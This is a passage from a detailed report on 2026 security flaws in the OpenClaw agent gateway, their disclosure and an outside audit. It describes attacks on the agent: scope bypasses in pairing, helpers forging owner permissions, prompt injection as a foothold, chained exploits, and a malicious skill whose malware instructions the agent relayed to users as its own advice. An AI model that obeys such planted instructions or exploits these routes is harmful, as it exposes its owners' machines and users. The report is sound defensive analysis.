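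But people can also approve a device by typing `/pair approve` in a chat with the agent. According to GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026), this command used the same function without passing on the caller's scopes. Wu Long's *When /pair approve Bypasses the Scope Guard* explains that the function treated the scopes as optional and compared them only if it received them, so it skipped the comparison for this command. The chat command had its own check, but for a connected client it checked only whether the client had some right to pair devices, not whether that right included creating administrators.

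The fix in version 2026.3.28 took eight lines of code and a test. Wu Long argues that optional security information is dangerous because a developer can leave it out without getting an error. If the function had required the scopes, the author of the chat command would have had to supply them. Refusing requests without scopes would also have been safer.

### How dangerous the pairing flaw was

The flaw became widely known through Goodin's (2026) Ars Technica article, *OpenClaw gives users yet another reason to be freaked out about security*. Goodin wrote that thousands of gateways might have been compromised without their owners noticing. He advised everyone who ran OpenClaw to assume theirs had been compromised and to check a week of logs for device approvals.

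The advice to check the logs was sound, since an unexpected approval would be a clear sign of misuse. The warning about thousands of victims rests on weaker evidence. Goodin took it from Blink, which makes an AI app builder. Blink claimed that 63 per cent of 135,000 exposed gateways had no authentication, and argued that any visitor to those gateways could obtain `operator.pairing` and then use the flaw to become an administrator.

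The 63 per cent figure is probably a misquotation of the share of vulnerable gateways in SecurityScorecard's scans. Blink also omits that the owner must approve a stranger's device before it gets any scope, unless automatic pairing applies. Goodin's article also blames the flaw on missing authentication, but the published notice describes a caller who already had pairing rights.

Steinberger replied in the Hacker News thread *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability* that the flaw resulted from "an incomplete fix" and that an attacker needed existing access to the gateway and permission to send commands. On Telegram, the default policy stops strangers before they can use any command. Steinberger considered the practical risk very low, especially for a gateway with a single user.

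Steinberger was defending his own project, but the severity score supports his main point. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) rates the flaw 9.9, above the range of 8.1 to 9.8 in Goodin's article, and that score also assumes an attacker with some access. On a typical personal gateway, only the owner has any access, and the owner is already an administrator.

His explanation also shows that anyone the owner had approved to send commands on Telegram could exploit the flaw, not just people with paired devices. A colleague who was only supposed to ask the agent questions could have approved their own laptop as an administrator, if the laptop could connect to the gateway to request pairing. Goodin's advice to assume a break-in was therefore excessive for most single owners but reasonable for a team sharing an agent.

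### Other approvals that went too far

Node approval had the same weakness. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026) records that the gateway did not consistently check whether the approver held every scope that a new node requested. OSV's *CVE-2026-42426* (2026) reports that versions before 2026.4.8 also let clients approve nodes with the `operator.write` scope instead of `operator.pairing`. Clients need `operator.write` to send the agent messages, which means far more clients are likely to have it. The flaw scores 8.7 because the new node might be able to run commands.

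A device could also gain scopes without anyone's approval. OSV's *CVE-2026-35625* (2026) describes a device that was paired only to read. If it reconnected from the gateway's own machine with the shared secret and requested administrator rights, the gateway granted them automatically. The exception for local programs thus covered later requests for more scopes as well as a device's first pairing. Coygeek had reported what seems to be the same problem on 19 March, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.3.25. The severity score is 8.5, which seems high for a flaw that required the shared secret.

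Two other flaws gave devices or users too much control over pairing. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37329 · Npm · Openclaw* describes a flaw that let a device with limited pairing rights see and answer other devices' pairing requests. The maintainers rated it low severity because the device could not exceed its own scopes, and they fixed it in version 2026.4.20. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026) reported that approved chat senders who were not the owner could issue the codes that new devices use to start pairing. Like the March flaw, this one was in the chat version of a pairing command.

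### The Claw Chain and the question of ownership

In April, the data security company Cyera told OpenClaw about four flaws, which Cyera later called the Claw Chain. One of them, CVE-2026-44118 (severity score 7.8), let a program on the gateway's machine pretend to be acting for the owner.

OpenClaw can start helper programs, such as another AI agent, to carry out part of a task. A helper calls OpenClaw's tools through a local server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Only the owner may use some of these tools, but the agent may also be working for someone else the owner has approved, so the server has to identify whom each helper is acting for.

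According to Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026), when OpenClaw started a helper, it used an environment variable, a setting that a program inherits from whatever started it, to record whether the request came from the owner. The helper copied this value into a header of every request it made, and the server accepted the value without checking it against anything else.

A helper working for a guest could therefore change the value and gain the owner's tools. It could then alter the gateway's configuration and security policy, schedule jobs, and manage nodes. Each request carried a valid token, so the server authenticated the helper correctly, but it wrongly let the helper state its own permissions.

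To use the flaw, an attacker needed a program already running on the machine with a valid token. Prompt injection or a malicious plugin could provide such a program. The flaw mattered most where the owner had sandboxed the helper, because a program outside a sandbox can usually edit the gateway's settings directly.

The repair removed the claim. According to OpenClaw's notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026), the server now issues one token for the owner's requests and a different one for everyone else's. It uses only the token to determine who is calling, and a helper cannot turn one token into the other.

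OpenClaw fixed all four flaws in version 2026.4.22, but the local server needed another repair soon afterwards. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026) reports that callers who were not the owner could still bypass the restrictions on the owner's tools and the checks that run before a tool call. OpenClaw fixed this flaw, which has a score of 6.6, in version 2026.4.24. An owner who installed the version named in reports about the Claw Chain would still have been vulnerable to this later flaw.

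Two of the other three flaws let an attacker read or write files outside a sandbox by swapping a file between the safety check and the file's use. The third let an approved command reveal secrets such as API keys.

Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) presents the four flaws as steps in an attack in which the attacker starts with a foothold, collects secrets, gains the owner's powers and leaves a back door. The word "chain" is somewhat misleading because, by Cyera's own account, an attacker with a foothold in the sandbox can use three of the flaws independently. None of the four provides that foothold. Cyera also cites its large counts of public gateways as evidence of the danger, but exploiting these flaws requires influence over the agent, which an attacker can gain through a web page or plugin even if the gateway has no public address.

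### Whether the network can be trusted

OpenClaw's maintainers argue that many of these flaws matter little if owners follow the instructions. Their notice on the device check says that if only trusted users can reach the gateway, there is typically nobody to exploit the flaw. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* does not accept public internet exposure as a vulnerability, and it relies on the rule of one trust boundary per gateway.

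The argument holds for someone who runs a gateway alone and keeps it on the loopback address, because no stranger can reach it through a tailnet and no colleagues use it with limited rights. The Claw Chain is an exception, because a malicious plugin or web page can influence an agent even on the most private network.

Scanners found tens of thousands of gateways on the public internet. Steinberger objected on Hacker News that people who run such scans wrongly assume they could connect to every gateway they detect. This is a good reply to Blink's claim about the pairing flaw, because exploiting that flaw required access. But it doesn't apply to the login flaws, which let a stranger without a token read the panel's start-up settings or reach a plugin through an oddly written address, even if the gateway had a password.

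The maintainers' advice on remote access was not entirely consistent either. In the policy, they tell owners not to expose the web interface to the public internet and warn that it "is not hardened for public exposure". They also recommend Tailscale's Serve or Funnel for remote access. Serve keeps the gateway inside the tailnet, but Funnel exposes it to the public internet. OpenClaw requires a password for Funnel, so owners who use Funnel depend on the gateway's login checks having no gaps.

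A tailnet can include people the owner would not trust with the agent. A family's tailnet may include a teenager's gaming computer, and a company's may include every employee's laptop. Tailscale confirms whose device is connecting, but not that the device is free of malware. The notice on the device check advises owners to restrict which users and devices can reach the gateway, but they have to set up those rules themselves.

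Settings that are reasonable on their own can also be unsafe together. Some owners switch off the gateway's login because a reverse proxy in front of it already checks visitors. According to *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day*, if they also turned on Tailscale Serve, they opened the gateway to the entire tailnet, because that traffic did not pass through the proxy. Switching off the gateway's login also removed the login from the server that controls the agent's browser. The post estimates that at least four of coygeek's eight findings were harmless on a purely local gateway and became critical only after the owner exposed it.

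The maintainers' model fits businesses least well. The policy allows a company to share an agent if everyone using it trusts one another and uses it only for work. Cyera describes companies that use OpenClaw for IT support and customer service, though its examples come largely from vendors' articles and do not show how common this is. Companies cannot assume that trust with customers who write to a support agent. Even among colleagues, an attacker with one stolen chat account could have exploited the pairing flaw if that account could send the agent commands.

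OpenClaw's current instructions for Tailscale login also assume that the gateway's machine is trustworthy. If untrusted code may run there, the owner should turn the feature off and require a token or password. This assumption clearly holds for few agent gateways, because they run commands chosen by a model that OpenClaw does not trust.

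## How hundreds of flaws were reported, fixed and published

On 3 February 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers released a fix for CVE-2026-28472, which let a client skip the device check by sending an unverified token. The US government's vulnerability database did not list the flaw until 5 March. During those 30 days, anyone could read the repaired code, but owners who relied on the database had no particular reason to update. Hundreds of other OpenClaw flaws went through the same stages that spring.

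### One flaw from start to finish

The flaw was about two weeks old when the maintainers released the fix. Vibe Security Radar's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), an entry on a site that uses AI models to trace flaws to AI-written code, attributes it to a change made on 20 January. Until then, the gateway had refused every client without a device identity. A contributor working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 added an exception for clients that sent a token, but the gateway applied the exception before checking the token. Three models from different companies traced the flaw to this change. The change's title supports this finding because it describes letting token login bypass the device requirement.

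Petr Šimeček of the security company AISLE reported the flaw privately. The public records give no date for the report, but he must have made it between 20 January and 3 February. The later dates come mainly from GitHub's *OpenClaw's gateway connect could skip device identity checks when auth.token was present* (2026) and MITRE's official catalogue entry, *CVE-2026-28472* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the release |
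|---|---|---|
| 20 January | A code change introduces the flaw | 14 days before |
| By 3 February | Šimeček reports it; the fix enters the public code | Not known |
| 3 February | OpenClaw releases version 2026.2.2 | 0 |
| 14 February | OpenClaw publishes its advisory | 11 |
| 17 February | GitHub adds the advisory to its shared database | 14 |
| 27 February | VulnCheck reserves a CVE number | 24 |
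| 5 March | The CVE and national database entries appear | 30 |

These notices reach different people. The project's advisory appears on OpenClaw's own GitHub page, which few owners check. GitHub's shared database supplies data to many security tools. Snyk, a commercial scanner, published its entry, *Missing Authentication for Critical Function* (2026), a day after GitHub's. Companies often track flaws by CVE number, and this one had no public number for 30 days. The national database added little to that delay. NVD's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) lists VulnCheck as its source and, according to OSV's timestamps, appeared 17 minutes after the original.

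The severity scores also differ between records. GitHub's version 3 score is 9.8, while VulnCheck's score in the MITRE record is 8.1 because VulnCheck judged the attack harder to carry out.

### A fix that anyone could read

An open-source project has to publish the corrected code to distribute a fix. OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): require shared auth before device bypass* states the problem in its title and in the change log. It also includes an automated test that connects with a false token and no device identity, and checks that the gateway refuses the connection. Such a test keeps the flaw from returning, but it also shows readers how the attack worked.

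The release notes for version 2026.2.2, preserved in OpenClaw's *chore* (2026), listed the fix 11 days before the advisory was published. It was one of 20 fixes in the notes, and six of the entries began with "Security". Its entry omitted Tailscale, the severity and the vulnerable versions. An attacker could find these details in the code, but an ordinary owner would have had to wait for the advisory.

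Delaying the advisory mostly kept the information from owners, because the fix's title, the change log and the test already explained the flaw to anyone who could program. A delay can give owners time to update before a plain explanation reaches attackers, but it works best when the fix itself is hard to interpret.

This delay probably did little harm. In an assessment dated 9 March and included in the MITRE record, CISA listed no known attacks and judged the attack hard to automate. Snyk's entry shows an estimated 0.04 per cent chance of exploitation within 30 days. The delay would have been more serious for a flaw that worked on every default installation.

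The maintainers later changed how they prepared advisories. Miggo reproduces an early draft of the notice about Tailscale login on ordinary web requests (CVE-2026-32045), which the maintainers wrote before the fixed version was out. The draft already identified the fix and the planned version so that they could publish it as soon as the package was available. OpenClaw (2026) released that version on 21 February, but the notice reached GitHub's shared database ten days later, on 3 March.

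According to OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v*, which covers start-up settings that strangers could read, the maintainers also confirmed before publishing the notice that the downloadable package contained the fix and that the relevant tests passed. This keeps them from telling owners to install a version that is not yet available or lacks the fix.

### Two notices for one flaw

The Tailscale flaw CVE-2026-32045 also shows that records of a single flaw can differ. According to OSV, the project's own notice, GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8, entered GitHub's database with a version 4 severity score of 6.9 (medium). The CVE entry followed on 21 March, and OSV lists its score as 8.2 (high). Less than three hours later, a second notice for the flaw, GHSA-qwmf-95r9-gx9x, was added to GitHub's database.

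GitLab's *GHSA-qwmf-95r9-gx9x* (2026) keeps the second notice's description, which repeats the CVE entry almost word for word. GitHub probably imported the new entry without matching it to the notice it already had. According to OSV's *GHSA-qwmf-95r9-gx9x* (2026), GitHub withdrew the duplicate on 24 March, three and a half days after it appeared.

The flaw has had four scores across these databases: 5.3, 5.9, 6.9 and 8.2. A company that immediately patches only high-severity flaws could have left this one unpatched on 3 March and treated it as urgent on 21 March, although the flaw itself had not changed. GitLab still lists both the withdrawn duplicate and an entry under the CVE number, so anyone who counts entries there will count the flaw at least twice.

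GitHub withdrew a duplicate advisory for the malicious-link flaw in February. GitLab's *GHSA-m8wm-r5vq-qjpg* (2026) records another duplicate, published on 6 May and marked as withdrawn by 11 May.

Even the finders' own pages contain errors. AISLE's *CVE-2026-28472* gives the CVSS version 4 score as 8.1, but the official record gives 9.2. A table in AISLE's announcement of its OpenClaw findings labels a flaw in how programs discover a gateway on the network as GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459, which is the identifier of the unrelated unverified-token flaw. The project's advisory is the safest source for which version an owner needs.

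### What 470 advisories had in common

In the largest study of these notices, Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 OpenClaw advisories dated 31 January to 15 April 2026 and sorted them by the part of the system where the flaw occurred. For selected cases, they also compared the code before and after the fix to find the assumption that had failed.

The advisories came in three waves. The first brought 73 by 16 February, and the second brought 150 in the remaining 12 days of the month, while developers were still merging fixes from the first. The third added 247 between the start of March and 15 April. The study also compares the whole set with an earlier sample from February:

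| Part of the system | February sample | Share | By 15 April | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 40 | 21.1% | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat adapters | 35 | 18.4% | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command allowlist and approvals | 46 | 24.2% | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools for files, commands and the browser | 40 | 21.1% | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox container | 17 | 8.9% | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 3.7% | 28 | 6.0% |
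| Text given to the model | 5 | 2.6% | 11 | 2.3% |
| Operating system, model provider and links between agents | 0 | 0% | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 100% | 470 | 100% |

By April, just over half of the advisories concerned the two places where outsiders first reach an agent, the gateway's connections and its chat adapters. The gateway's connections also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 high, or 45 per cent of the advisories in that group. The sandbox had far fewer advisories, but 16 of its 39 were critical or high.

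The February sample contains 190 advisories, but the first two waves add up to 223 by the end of the month. The researchers may have taken the sample before the second wave ended, but they do not give a cut-off date or explain the 33 missing cases. The shift in shares between February and April is therefore less certain than the decimal places suggest. Much of the detailed analysis also still uses the February figures, so the study's explanations are based on fewer advisories than the full 470.

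Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of the flaws to what they call a closed-world assumption, in which developers wrote each part as though everything that reached it came from a cooperative source. In the sandbox, for example, OpenClaw passed the container's settings to Docker without checking them, so someone who could influence those settings could give the agent control of Docker and, through it, the host machine. Developers added 691 lines to fix this and removed only six, because no check had existed before.

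OpenClaw had a similar problem with messages between agents. It stored them as if a person had typed them, so an outsider who misled one agent could give orders to another. OpenClaw now records where each message came from and labels those from other agents before the model reads them.

The study combines several flaws into one attack to show what can happen when no single check covers a request from beginning to end. An agent's tool call could set the address of the gateway to contact, and the connection to that address carried the gateway's access token. An attacker who received the token could then use the gateway to rewrite a node's list of approved commands, and the node would run any command the attacker had added. Developers fixed the last step by stopping the gateway from forwarding changes to that list as ordinary node commands.

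Suwansathit and colleagues describe this attack as unauthenticated, which is true only in the sense that the attacker needs no credentials at the start. The attacker must already be able to influence the agent's tool calls. The example is still persuasive because none of the individual ratings reflected how much damage the flaws could do together.

The study also describes an attack that no login check could have stopped. A skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, posed as a finance tool and contained instructions to install a supposedly necessary program, which was malware. The agent passed these instructions on to users as if they were its own advice. The number of advisories is a poor measure of this risk, since one malicious skill can reach many people without any flaw in the code.

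### One assumption about commands, patched three times

An owner can let an agent run certain commands freely and require approval for all others. To enforce such an allowlist, OpenClaw read the text of a command and worked out what it would do. But the shell, the program that interprets commands on the machine, and the programs it starts can understand the same text differently. Between 22 and 24 February, developers fixed three flaws that resulted from this difference:

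- The shell joins lines that are broken in a certain way. OpenClaw's check did not, so it could miss a command hidden inside an approved one. It now rejects commands with such breaks.
- Some program files contain many small tools. If an owner approved one of these tools, OpenClaw could record approval for the whole file, including a tool that runs any command. Developers wrote a new module that identifies the tool inside the file.
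- Many programs accept shortened names for their options. OpenClaw blocked certain dangerous options only when the name appeared in full. It now expands short forms first and rejects options it does not recognise.

The developers treated the three flaws as separate bugs and fixed them in separate changes. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that all three came from the assumption that a program can tell what a command will do by reading its text. By mid-February, AISLE's published findings already included two bypasses that showed this assumption was wrong, one using nested commands and the other using the Windows command interpreter.

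The study suggests running approved programs directly, with no shell to reinterpret the text. This would have prevented the flaw with broken lines, but probably not the other two, because a multi-tool file and a program's shortened options behave the same way without a shell. Running programs directly would also stop owners from approving commands that combine several programs. A short allowlist of programs with narrow functions is easier to enforce than many exceptions for powerful ones.

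These flaws mattered only to owners who had restricted their agent's commands, because the standard single-owner setup has no allowlist to bypass. OpenClaw's security policy describes approvals as a guardrail in one passage and lists them among its security boundaries in another. The passages are consistent if approvals protect the owner from the model but do not separate people who share a gateway. Under that reading, a bypass is a real flaw, and the maintainers treated it as one.

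### Who found the flaws

AISLE found more of the early flaws than anyone else. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the company's AI system discovered 15 of the first 73, or 21 per cent, within a couple of weeks. One was critical, nine were high severity and five were moderate. Most let a caller get past a check meant to keep strangers away from the agent.

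The critical flaw was in the voice-call plugin, which was supposed to accept calls only from numbers on the owner's list. It compared only the last part of a number and accepted callers whose number was missing. An anonymous caller could therefore speak to the agent and have it use its tools. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4, though it affected only owners who had set up the plugin to answer calls.

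Fort calls the AI system autonomous, but the credits name three people at AISLE, including Fort and Šimeček, without showing how much each contributed. AISLE also sells this kind of analysis. Other people worked on some of the same flaws. OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.2.12 include thanks to the researcher coygeek for work on two of the 15, though coygeek may have helped fix them rather than find them.

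The first 73 advisories look more like the work of many people searching a newly famous program at the same time than a single planned review. Suwansathit and colleagues describe them as a coordinated audit, but that does not fit Fort's list of credits. The list has 75 credits because some advisories name more than one finder. The largest totals are 15 for AISLE, nine for Vincent Koc and six for p80n-sec. Finders outside the six most productive sources received 31.

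### What a flood of reports costs

OpenClaw's maintainers also had to read many reports that turned out to be invalid. According to *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post by Steinberger, the project received 1,309 private reports between 10 January and 30 April, about 12 a day. It published 535 as advisories and closed 746, or 57 per cent, as invalid. The remaining 28 were presumably still open.

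Reports marked critical were the least reliable. Of 109 such reports, the maintainers published 14 and rejected 95, or 87 per cent, compared with a rejection rate of 54 per cent for all other reports. Maintainers cannot safely ignore a report marked critical, so these reports also interrupt their work the most.

Language models have made invalid reports easy to produce. A model can write a confident account that names real functions in the code but describes no usable attack, and a maintainer may need much longer to disprove it than the sender took to create it. If each of the 746 invalid reports took only half an hour to check, together they would have taken more than nine weeks of full-time work, and most of OpenClaw's maintainers have other jobs.

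Steinberger compares OpenClaw to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which ended its bug bounty in January after a flood of similar reports. But OpenClaw has never paid for reports. People sent them anyway because, according to Steinberger, a CVE in such a famous project helps a researcher's career. Ending payments may therefore do little to reduce reports to a project that offers this kind of recognition.

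AI also helped the maintainers. OpenAI gave them Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws, and ClawSweeper sorts incoming issues and proposed changes. But an automated check also wrongly marked some skills on ClawHub as suspicious. Of the more than 700 moderation cases the team closed there in one month, about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills had been wrongly marked.

### How the project decides what counts

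On 8 February, OpenClaw's security policy, a file called SECURITY.md, was about a page long. The project asked people reporting flaws for little more than steps to reproduce the problem, an assessment of its impact and, if possible, a small demonstration. By March the policy was several times longer and set out whom the gateway trusts and which reports the maintainers will reject. It names Jamieson O'Reilly, who found the open control panels in January, as the person responsible for security and trust.

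To have a report handled quickly, someone who finds a flaw in OpenClaw now has to identify the faulty lines in the current code and supply a working demonstration against the latest version. They must also show which of OpenClaw's documented boundaries the attack crosses, and state that the attack does not depend on hostile people sharing one gateway. When several people report the same flaw, the maintainers may keep the earliest good report and close the rest.

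The policy lists behaviour that reporters often mistake for a flaw. OpenClaw is designed to let plugins installed by the owner run code, and to let anyone with the owner's token control the agent. A report is valid if, for example, a stranger can load the plugin without logging in. The policy gives volunteers a written reason to close a bad report, so they don't have to argue each case from the beginning.

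The policy also gives the project wide discretion, since the people who defend the code decide what counts as a flaw. Rejected reports stay private, so outsiders cannot check how many of the 746 were really worthless. Some evidence suggests that the maintainers do not dismiss every report the policy might allow them to. The policy treats anyone who has logged in to the gateway as a trusted operator, yet they fixed and published the pairing flaw that let a limited device approve an administrator.

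Steinberger's objection to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper, depends on what the project regards as normal use. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and reported serious failures. Steinberger says they switched off guardrails, gave the agents broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. His objection about the guardrails is fair if they were off. But according to the March policy, the sandbox is off by default and commands then run on the host, so running the agents without a sandbox matched an ordinary installation.

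### What hardening cost users

Fixing hundreds of flaws also made OpenClaw less convenient. Steinberger writes that the team tightened allowlists and accepted that some features would stop working, even in single-machine setups that had been safe. Most of the hardening addresses threats that the typical owner never faces, because they affect gateways used by several people. The team made the changes because companies had begun to use OpenClaw seriously.

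The gateway can start an agent when another program sends it a web request. Before version 2026.2.12, that program could choose which conversation the request joined. The new version blocked this by default, so owners whose automation relied on it had to change their settings, either to assign a fixed conversation or to restore the old behaviour.

Such changes give owners a reason to postpone updates. Someone whose home automation broke after the last update may wait a few weeks before installing the next one, which may contain an urgent security fix. Releasing security fixes separately would reduce this risk but add work for maintainers who were already handling a dozen reports a day.

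The team also made changes that did not remove features. It moved functions out of the core into plugins, so owners no longer have to run code for functions they don't need. Steinberger used to publish releases alone, but a second foundation employee now takes part, and each release must pass scripted checks and be approved.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for OpenClaw's flaws range from about a hundred to more than a thousand. Most of these totals are compatible once differences in date and unit are taken into account. The *OpenClaw Security Report* by CertiK, a software auditing company, gives a much lower figure for CVEs than for advisories.

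| Source | What it counts | Up to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | Published advisories | 16 February | 73 |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | Advisories in the first two waves | 28 February | 223 |
| CertiK | Published advisories | Before 18 March | More than 280 |
| CertiK | CVEs | Before 18 March | More than 100 |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | Advisories in all three waves | 15 April | 470 |
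| OpenClaw | Published advisories | 30 April | 535 |
| OpenClaw | All private reports, including invalid ones | 30 April | 1,309 |

The advisory figures form a plausible running total, so most of the difference between CertiK's 280 and the study's 470 comes from the four weeks between them. CVE totals are lower because some advisories never get a CVE number and others get one weeks later, as happened with the unverified-token flaw. Although the study describes its 470 advisories as "filed", they are comparable to the 535 advisories the project published, not to the 1,309 reports.

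Totals for allowlist bypasses in chat apps are harder to compare. CertiK counts more than 60 by mid-March, while Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 in their February sample. CertiK's data run several weeks longer. CertiK also seems to use a broader category, which includes missing webhook checks and confusion between private and group permissions, whereas the study's 13 were supposed to concern changeable names.

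The number of advisories also depends on how a project groups its flaws, so it is an unreliable measure of danger. The three command-allowlist flaws were published as three advisories, although they all came from the same mistaken assumption. A project that described them in a single notice would have had two fewer advisories but been no safer.

### Weak code or close scrutiny

The 535 advisories could be read as a sign that OpenClaw is exceptionally insecure, and the speed of its development supports that reading. Willison (2026) noted in mid-February that the project had reached 10,000 commits, or recorded code changes, from 600 contributors in less than three months. That is more than 120 changes a day, too many for a few maintainers to examine closely, and one of them created the unverified-token flaw.

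But the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look. OpenClaw was famous, its code was public, and researchers had new AI tools that could read all of it. Fort reports that AISLE's system also found 12 CVEs in OpenSSL, an encryption library that experts had examined for decades. That makes a long list for a program a few months old less surprising. An obscure agent gateway may have no advisories because no one has searched it for flaws.

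Researchers found so many flaws because they examined the code closely, so the kinds of flaws are better evidence of a weakness in the design than their number. Several adapters trusted a name that the sender could change, and the gateway repeatedly treated a local connection as the owner's. Close scrutiny doesn't explain why these mistakes recurred, but it did have a benefit. With so many people reading the code, the unverified-token flaw existed for only about two weeks before a fix was available.

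Steinberger attributes the recent fall in reports to hardening. Publication slowed from about 12 advisories a day in late February to five in the next wave and four in the second half of April. Safer code could explain this, but so could stricter rules for reports or researchers moving on to newer targets. A planned audit is a better test of security than the number of reports, because its testers choose what to examine and continue even after public interest has faded.

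## The outside audit of 2026 and what it still found

In September 2026, OpenClaw described the results of a planned audit by Trail of Bits, a company that reviews software for security flaws. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI runs with the company. According to ClawBeat, the audit confirmed 24 flaws after more than six months of patching. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low, and none was critical.

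There is little public evidence for these figures. ClawBeat's page is a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's own post, and Trail of Bits' programme page has no field report on OpenClaw. The 27 private advisories covered 24 flaws, and the summary doesn't explain the difference. Some advisories may have been duplicates or invalid. ClawBeat also writes that the maintainers fixed all "actionable" issues, but it's unclear whether they decided against fixing others.

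### How Patch the Planet works

According to OpenAI's 22 June announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), maintainers first explain what their project needs and where more security work would help most. Engineers from Trail of Bits then search the code with OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, which specialises in security.

One of their automated searches extracts the mistake behind each of a set of old CVEs and looks for similar mistakes in the code under review. Other AI agents discard duplicates and likely false alarms, and an engineer checks the rest by hand. This method would suit OpenClaw, whose developers have repeated a few mistakes many times, but neither company has said whether the engineers used it there.

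Before the maintainers receive any finding, an engineer reproduces the flaw, checks it against the project's threat model (a description of whom the program trusts and what it defends against), and corrects the severity rating. Trail of Bits also writes patches and tests. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to publish the flaws.

In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, including curl and Python. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports 64 proposed code changes, 37 of them accepted, and 51 public issues, 19 of them already fixed. These totals leave out most of the flaws the engineers reported privately. OpenClaw is not among the projects the post names, so it probably joined later.

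Some of the first week's findings resemble OpenClaw's flaws, which shows that such mistakes also occur in older projects. For example, aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, could send login credentials in response to a request from the wrong website, much as OpenClaw's control panel sent its token to the wrong gateway.

A later count on Trail of Bits' programme page covers 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues. Projects had accepted patches for 472 issues, or 23 per cent, while 1,376 still had no patch. By that standard, OpenClaw's maintainers were quick. The audit's reports were also better than usual. At least 24 flaws from 27 advisories proved valid, whereas the maintainers had rejected 57 per cent of the private reports they received up to April.

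### Four causes that kept recurring

ClawBeat lists the recurring causes without describing the individual flaws. Other OpenClaw flaws show how each one works.

The first cause is that permissions get lost between the steps of a request. GitLab describes a client that had the scope `operator.write`, which lets it send messages, but lacked `operator.approvals`. The gateway rejected the request when this client tried to approve a command directly, but the client could send `/approve` in a chat instead. The gateway handled that message through an internal client with wider privileges, so the approval went through. To prevent this, the gateway has to pass the original sender's permissions to every later step.

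Security checks can also fail when a program has several names for the same thing. If an owner blocks a conversation under one name, a request that uses another name may still reach it. GitLab records a similar flaw in OpenClaw's protection against requests to private network addresses. The code checked for the loopback address in its usual form but not in a longer form used in IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses.

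In other cases, OpenClaw checked one thing and then used another. Its Mac app asked the owner to confirm messages that arrived through a link, but displayed only the first 240 characters. When the owner clicked "Run", the agent received the whole message.

Timing can cause the same problem, as it did in two of the Claw Chain flaws. The site stack.watch, which lists CVEs by product, describes a similar flaw in one of OpenClaw's sandboxes that could make OpenClaw delete or rename a file elsewhere on the machine. Version 2026.7.1 fixed it.

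The last cause is access that continues after someone has revoked it. Suppose a colleague starts a long task and the owner then removes them from the allowlist. If the gateway checked permissions only at the start, the agent would continue the task. ClawBeat reports that OpenClaw's lesson from the audit was to check permissions again while an agent is working.

Vulners' *CVE-2026-41916* reports that before version 2026.4.8, the gateway kept using its old login settings, even for new connections, after an owner had changed and reloaded them. If an owner replaced a stolen token this way, the thief's copy might have kept working.

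OpenClaw had already fixed flaws of all these kinds before the audit ended, but more remained. This supports Suwansathit and colleagues' argument that fixing each flaw separately leaves the underlying assumption in place.

### What the severity ratings can show

The audit found no critical flaws, but this is weak evidence that OpenClaw's code had improved, because critical flaws had always been a small share of the project's advisories. Of the 535 advisories published by the end of April, 14 (2.6 per cent) came from reports marked critical. If the audit's 24 flaws had been drawn at random from the same mix, there would still have been a 53 per cent chance that none was critical.

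The small share of high-severity flaws is more informative. Only 8 per cent of the audit's findings were rated high, whereas 45 per cent of the advisories about gateway connections up to mid-April were rated high or critical. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap.

Part of the gap may come from stricter rating. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless given a threat model and severity criteria, and its engineers correct the ratings before sending a report. Independent researchers have less reason to rate their own discoveries modestly. Even so, it is a good sign that skilled engineers using a strong model looked for serious flaws and found only two rated high.

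Ratings also don't measure what several flaws can do together, as in the combined attack that Suwansathit and colleagues described. ClawBeat does not mention whether the auditors tried to combine the flaws they found.

Knowing how many of the 24 flaws other people had already reported would help estimate how many remain undiscovered. The more the findings of two independent searches overlap, the fewer flaws both are likely to have missed. OpenClaw has published dozens of advisories a month, so the comparison should be possible once the audit's advisories are public and name their finders.

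The programme's successes show how much an audit can miss. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits said the project had been audited the year before and countless people had since run AI tools on its code. The engineers still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Another auditor with a newer model could likewise find new vulnerabilities in OpenClaw.

### What the auditors had time to examine

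OpenClaw calls the audit "broad". Trail of Bits' standard offer is one engineer for one week on each codebase. It is not public whether OpenClaw received more than that, which parts the engineers examined or when they did the work.

A week is a short time to audit a project of this size. OpenClaw's next major release contained more than 16,000 sets of code changes, and an engineer reading only those for a 40-hour week would have about nine seconds for each. Models can read far more code than a person, but someone still has to confirm what they find, so the engineers must have been selective.

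Trail of Bits compares findings with the project's threat model, so the audit's 24 findings are unlikely to include dangers that OpenClaw accepts by design. These include prompt injection that does not bypass a security check, and the sandbox being off by default, which TechSpot reports was still the case in the August release. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, adds that the new store for passwords and keys did not encrypt them on disk. An owner could install every fix from the audit and still have the sandbox off and passwords and keys unencrypted.

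### OpenAI's part in the audit

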